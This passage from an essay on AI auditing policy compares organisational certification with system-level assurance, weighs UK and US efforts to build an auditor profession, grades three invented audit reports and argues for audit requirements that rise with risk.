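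Brown draws the same distinction and wants both certification for the organisation and separate assurance for claims about how a system behaves. Brown's firm, BABL AI, audits algorithms and so benefits if buyers agree, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. A certificate is useful to a buyer even though it doesn't show whether the model has a fault today, because a vendor with working procedures is more likely to notice a fault and tell its customers.

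### Too few standards and too few auditors

The obvious remedy, certifying the model itself, requires criteria to certify it against. Brown reports that accounting firms handled the procedural parts of the first Digital Services Act audits well but were much less ready to assess how the algorithms behaved, because hardly any criteria existed and each firm developed its own. Verma and colleagues find a similar lack of standard measures for dataset quality, which NTIA wants auditors to judge. In April 2026, Virginia's legislature asked a commission to study what independent verification of AI would require, including which measures of risk are available.

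The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, employing about 12,500 people, but found that the quality of what they sold was unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Certificates of competence existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. Assurance firms struggled to hire people who understood machine learning, law and governance, and mostly trained their own auditors.

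The government compared three ways to raise quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying particular methods such as a bias audit, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals. Certifying methods too early could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder for firms to adopt better ones. Standards for accrediting firms were still few and narrow. This was a sensible order, though a qualified person may work for years without an agreed test to apply.

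Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, give reasons not to expect too much from professional certificates. They interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that an auditor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and who should certify it. Some thought standards would make audits consistent, while others had seen standards limit audits to what the standards covered. Fifteen interviews are too few to show which view is more common. The paper's recommendation that certificates come in separate tracks is still persuasive, because someone who can audit a lender may not know how to audit a social-media company.

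Progress since then has been slow. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to lay the foundations of an AI assurance profession, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. Its members include UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it for an initial year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium is due to produce: a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a way to register, and a list of the information auditors need for each type of work. Work on all three was still under way a year after the roadmap, according to techUK's *One year on*.

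On 18 August 2026, UKAS accredited PECB, a training and certification company, to certify individual ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, which the company describes as a world first (PECB, 2026). The certificate covers auditing management systems, but a hospital that wants someone to test a triage model still has no register to consult. It has to ask for names, earlier reports and, ideally, the results of a test with planted faults.

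### Three reports, graded

The conditions are easier to apply to actual documents. The three reports here are invented.

The first comes from the internal audit department of an engineering company, which examined the document-search tool that staff use. The report gives the tool's version and the company's target of 90 per cent correct answers. The auditors ran 300 queries with known answers, and the tool got 285 right, or 95 per cent. They also managed to open salary files from an ordinary account. After the IT department corrected the permissions, the auditors tried again and could not open the files. The report expires when anyone connects a new store of documents, and the auditors state in it that they tested only queries in English.

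The framework should accept an internal audit here, because only the company relies on the tool and an outsider would add little. But if the company later sells the tool, a customer shouldn't accept the same report, because the customer's files and permissions will be different.

The second is a black-box audit of a hiring filter by a firm the vendor hired. The auditors submitted 2,000 pairs of CVs that were identical except for a man's or a woman's first name. The filter passed the same share of CVs with men's names as with women's. The report discloses the fee, describes the method well, names the filter's version and concludes that the filter "shows no sex bias".

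**A framework should accept this audit for a limited purpose.** It is good evidence that the filter doesn't react to first names, so an employer can use it to rule out that crude kind of discrimination. It doesn't support the broader conclusion that the filter treats women and men alike. Suppose 40 per cent of the women who apply have had a long career break, compared with 10 per cent of the men, and the filter passes 40 per cent of applicants without a break but only 10 per cent of those with one. It then passes 28 per cent of women and 37 per cent of men, an impact ratio of 0.76. The paired CVs can't reveal this gap because both CVs in a pair have the same career history. An employer needs the selection rates of its own male and female applicants before it claims that the filter treats them alike.

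In the third case, a vendor offers a hospital an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that its triage model is safe. The certificate is genuine and current, and the certifier is accredited.

The hospital should **reject** the certificate as proof of safety. The auditors were competent and probably honest, but they audited the vendor's management system, and their criteria included no maximum number of missed emergencies, so even a more careful audit would not have answered the hospital's question. The hospital can keep the certificate as evidence of orderly management. It should then ask for the clinical evaluation, the version tested and the results on patients like its own. It can also ask the certifier to confirm the certificate's status and scope, and report the vendor's claim to the certifier, which has to act against misleading use of its certificates.

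The third document gets the lowest grade, although it came from the most formal process of the three. Ranking the documents by the auditor's prestige would have roughly reversed this order.

### Who should have to get an audit

A framework must also specify which systems need an audit and who should conduct it. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) make a strong case for requiring outside assessment by default for general-purpose models, a narrower policy than the simplest one, which is to require third-party audits for all systems. They point out that the EU already requires outside assessment for syringes and boilers, and argue that it would help small companies that build products on these models but have no power to demand evidence from the developers. Under their proposal, a developer would be exempt only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

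This reasoning works for a few models that thousands of companies use, but not for every AI system, because there aren't enough auditors. Suppose a fifth of Britain's 12,500 assurance workers carry out third-party audits for 220 days a year, which gives 550,000 working days. If British organisations run 150,000 AI systems, the auditors have less than four days for each. If only the riskiest 5 per cent need an outside audit, they have 73 days for each. Apart from the 12,500, these numbers are made up, but with any realistic ones, auditing every system would mean auditing most of them badly.

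Critics of compulsory audits also object to the expense. ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) quotes an analyst at its Center for Data Innovation who would rather see American businesses hire developers and engineers than "more auditors and lawyers", and prefers voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. This argument is plainly right for the document-search tool but much less convincing for the triage model, since the patients who would be harmed by a mistake have no say in whether the vendor volunteers.

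Accepting internal audits by default would cost less and let audits start sooner. But internal audits involve a conflict of interest and are least suited to new technology. Soder and Oueslati note that testers of general-purpose models have great freedom in choosing their methods, and each choice gives internal testers an opportunity to favour their employer.

The best of the three policies is to make audit requirements stricter as risk rises. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) likewise favours a mix, with outside evaluation for the riskiest systems. NTIA conceded that the audit market was too immature in 2024 to cover all high-risk systems, but expected a requirement to make it mature faster. A regulator can therefore announce the requirement now and apply it later, starting with systems that already have a test, such as hiring filters.

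The policy fails if companies can talk their way into a lower tier, which they have an incentive to do. The tier should depend more on facts that outsiders can check, such as whether the system ranks patients or rejects job applicants, than on a company's own estimate of the harm. The eight conditions should stay the same in every tier. Audits of higher-risk systems should be more independent and more frequent, with deeper access, but even an internal audit of a search tool should state what it didn't cover.

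### The charge of false credibility

Some critics think audits help companies more than the public. Three American advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, wrote in 2023 that regimes built mainly on auditing may be "strong on paper" but tend to empower the largest companies, burden small ones and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. They were especially critical of audits that a company does itself or pays a contractor to do.

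A lenient audit can leave more unsound systems on the market than no audit at all. In the earlier hiring example, 30 of the 100 filters are unsound. Suppose that without an audit, employers test the filters themselves and reject 60 per cent of the unsound ones, so 12 stay on the market. A lenient audit passes 24 of the 30. If employers rely on that pass and stop testing, all 24 stay on the market, twice as many as with no audit. The stricter audit passes only nine, so the public is better off than with no audit even if employers stop testing completely.

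Defenders of audits can fairly reply that buyers wouldn't become sceptical without them, because vendors would still call their products safe and buyers would have only the advertising to go on. The three groups also objected to auditing as the main safeguard, which few serious supporters want it to be. NTIA itself holds that independent audits don't reduce the need for regulators to inspect AI systems. And a weak audit can help a little if nobody becomes less careful because of it. If employers keep testing and catch 60 per cent of the 24 unsound filters, about ten remain, down from 12.

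The reply is weakest on that last condition, because most people never read an audit report. They see a logo or the word "audited", but not the list of limits on page 40. A framework that accepts reports for limited purposes has to state the purpose where people will see it. NTIA has proposed a national registry of AI audits that companies can disclose. Each entry could begin with one sentence giving the claim the report supports, the version and the expiry date. For the hiring filter, that sentence might include "Version 3.2 did not treat men's and women's first names differently; not tested on real applicants." The registry should also list rejected reports, or a vendor could keep buying audits until one passed.
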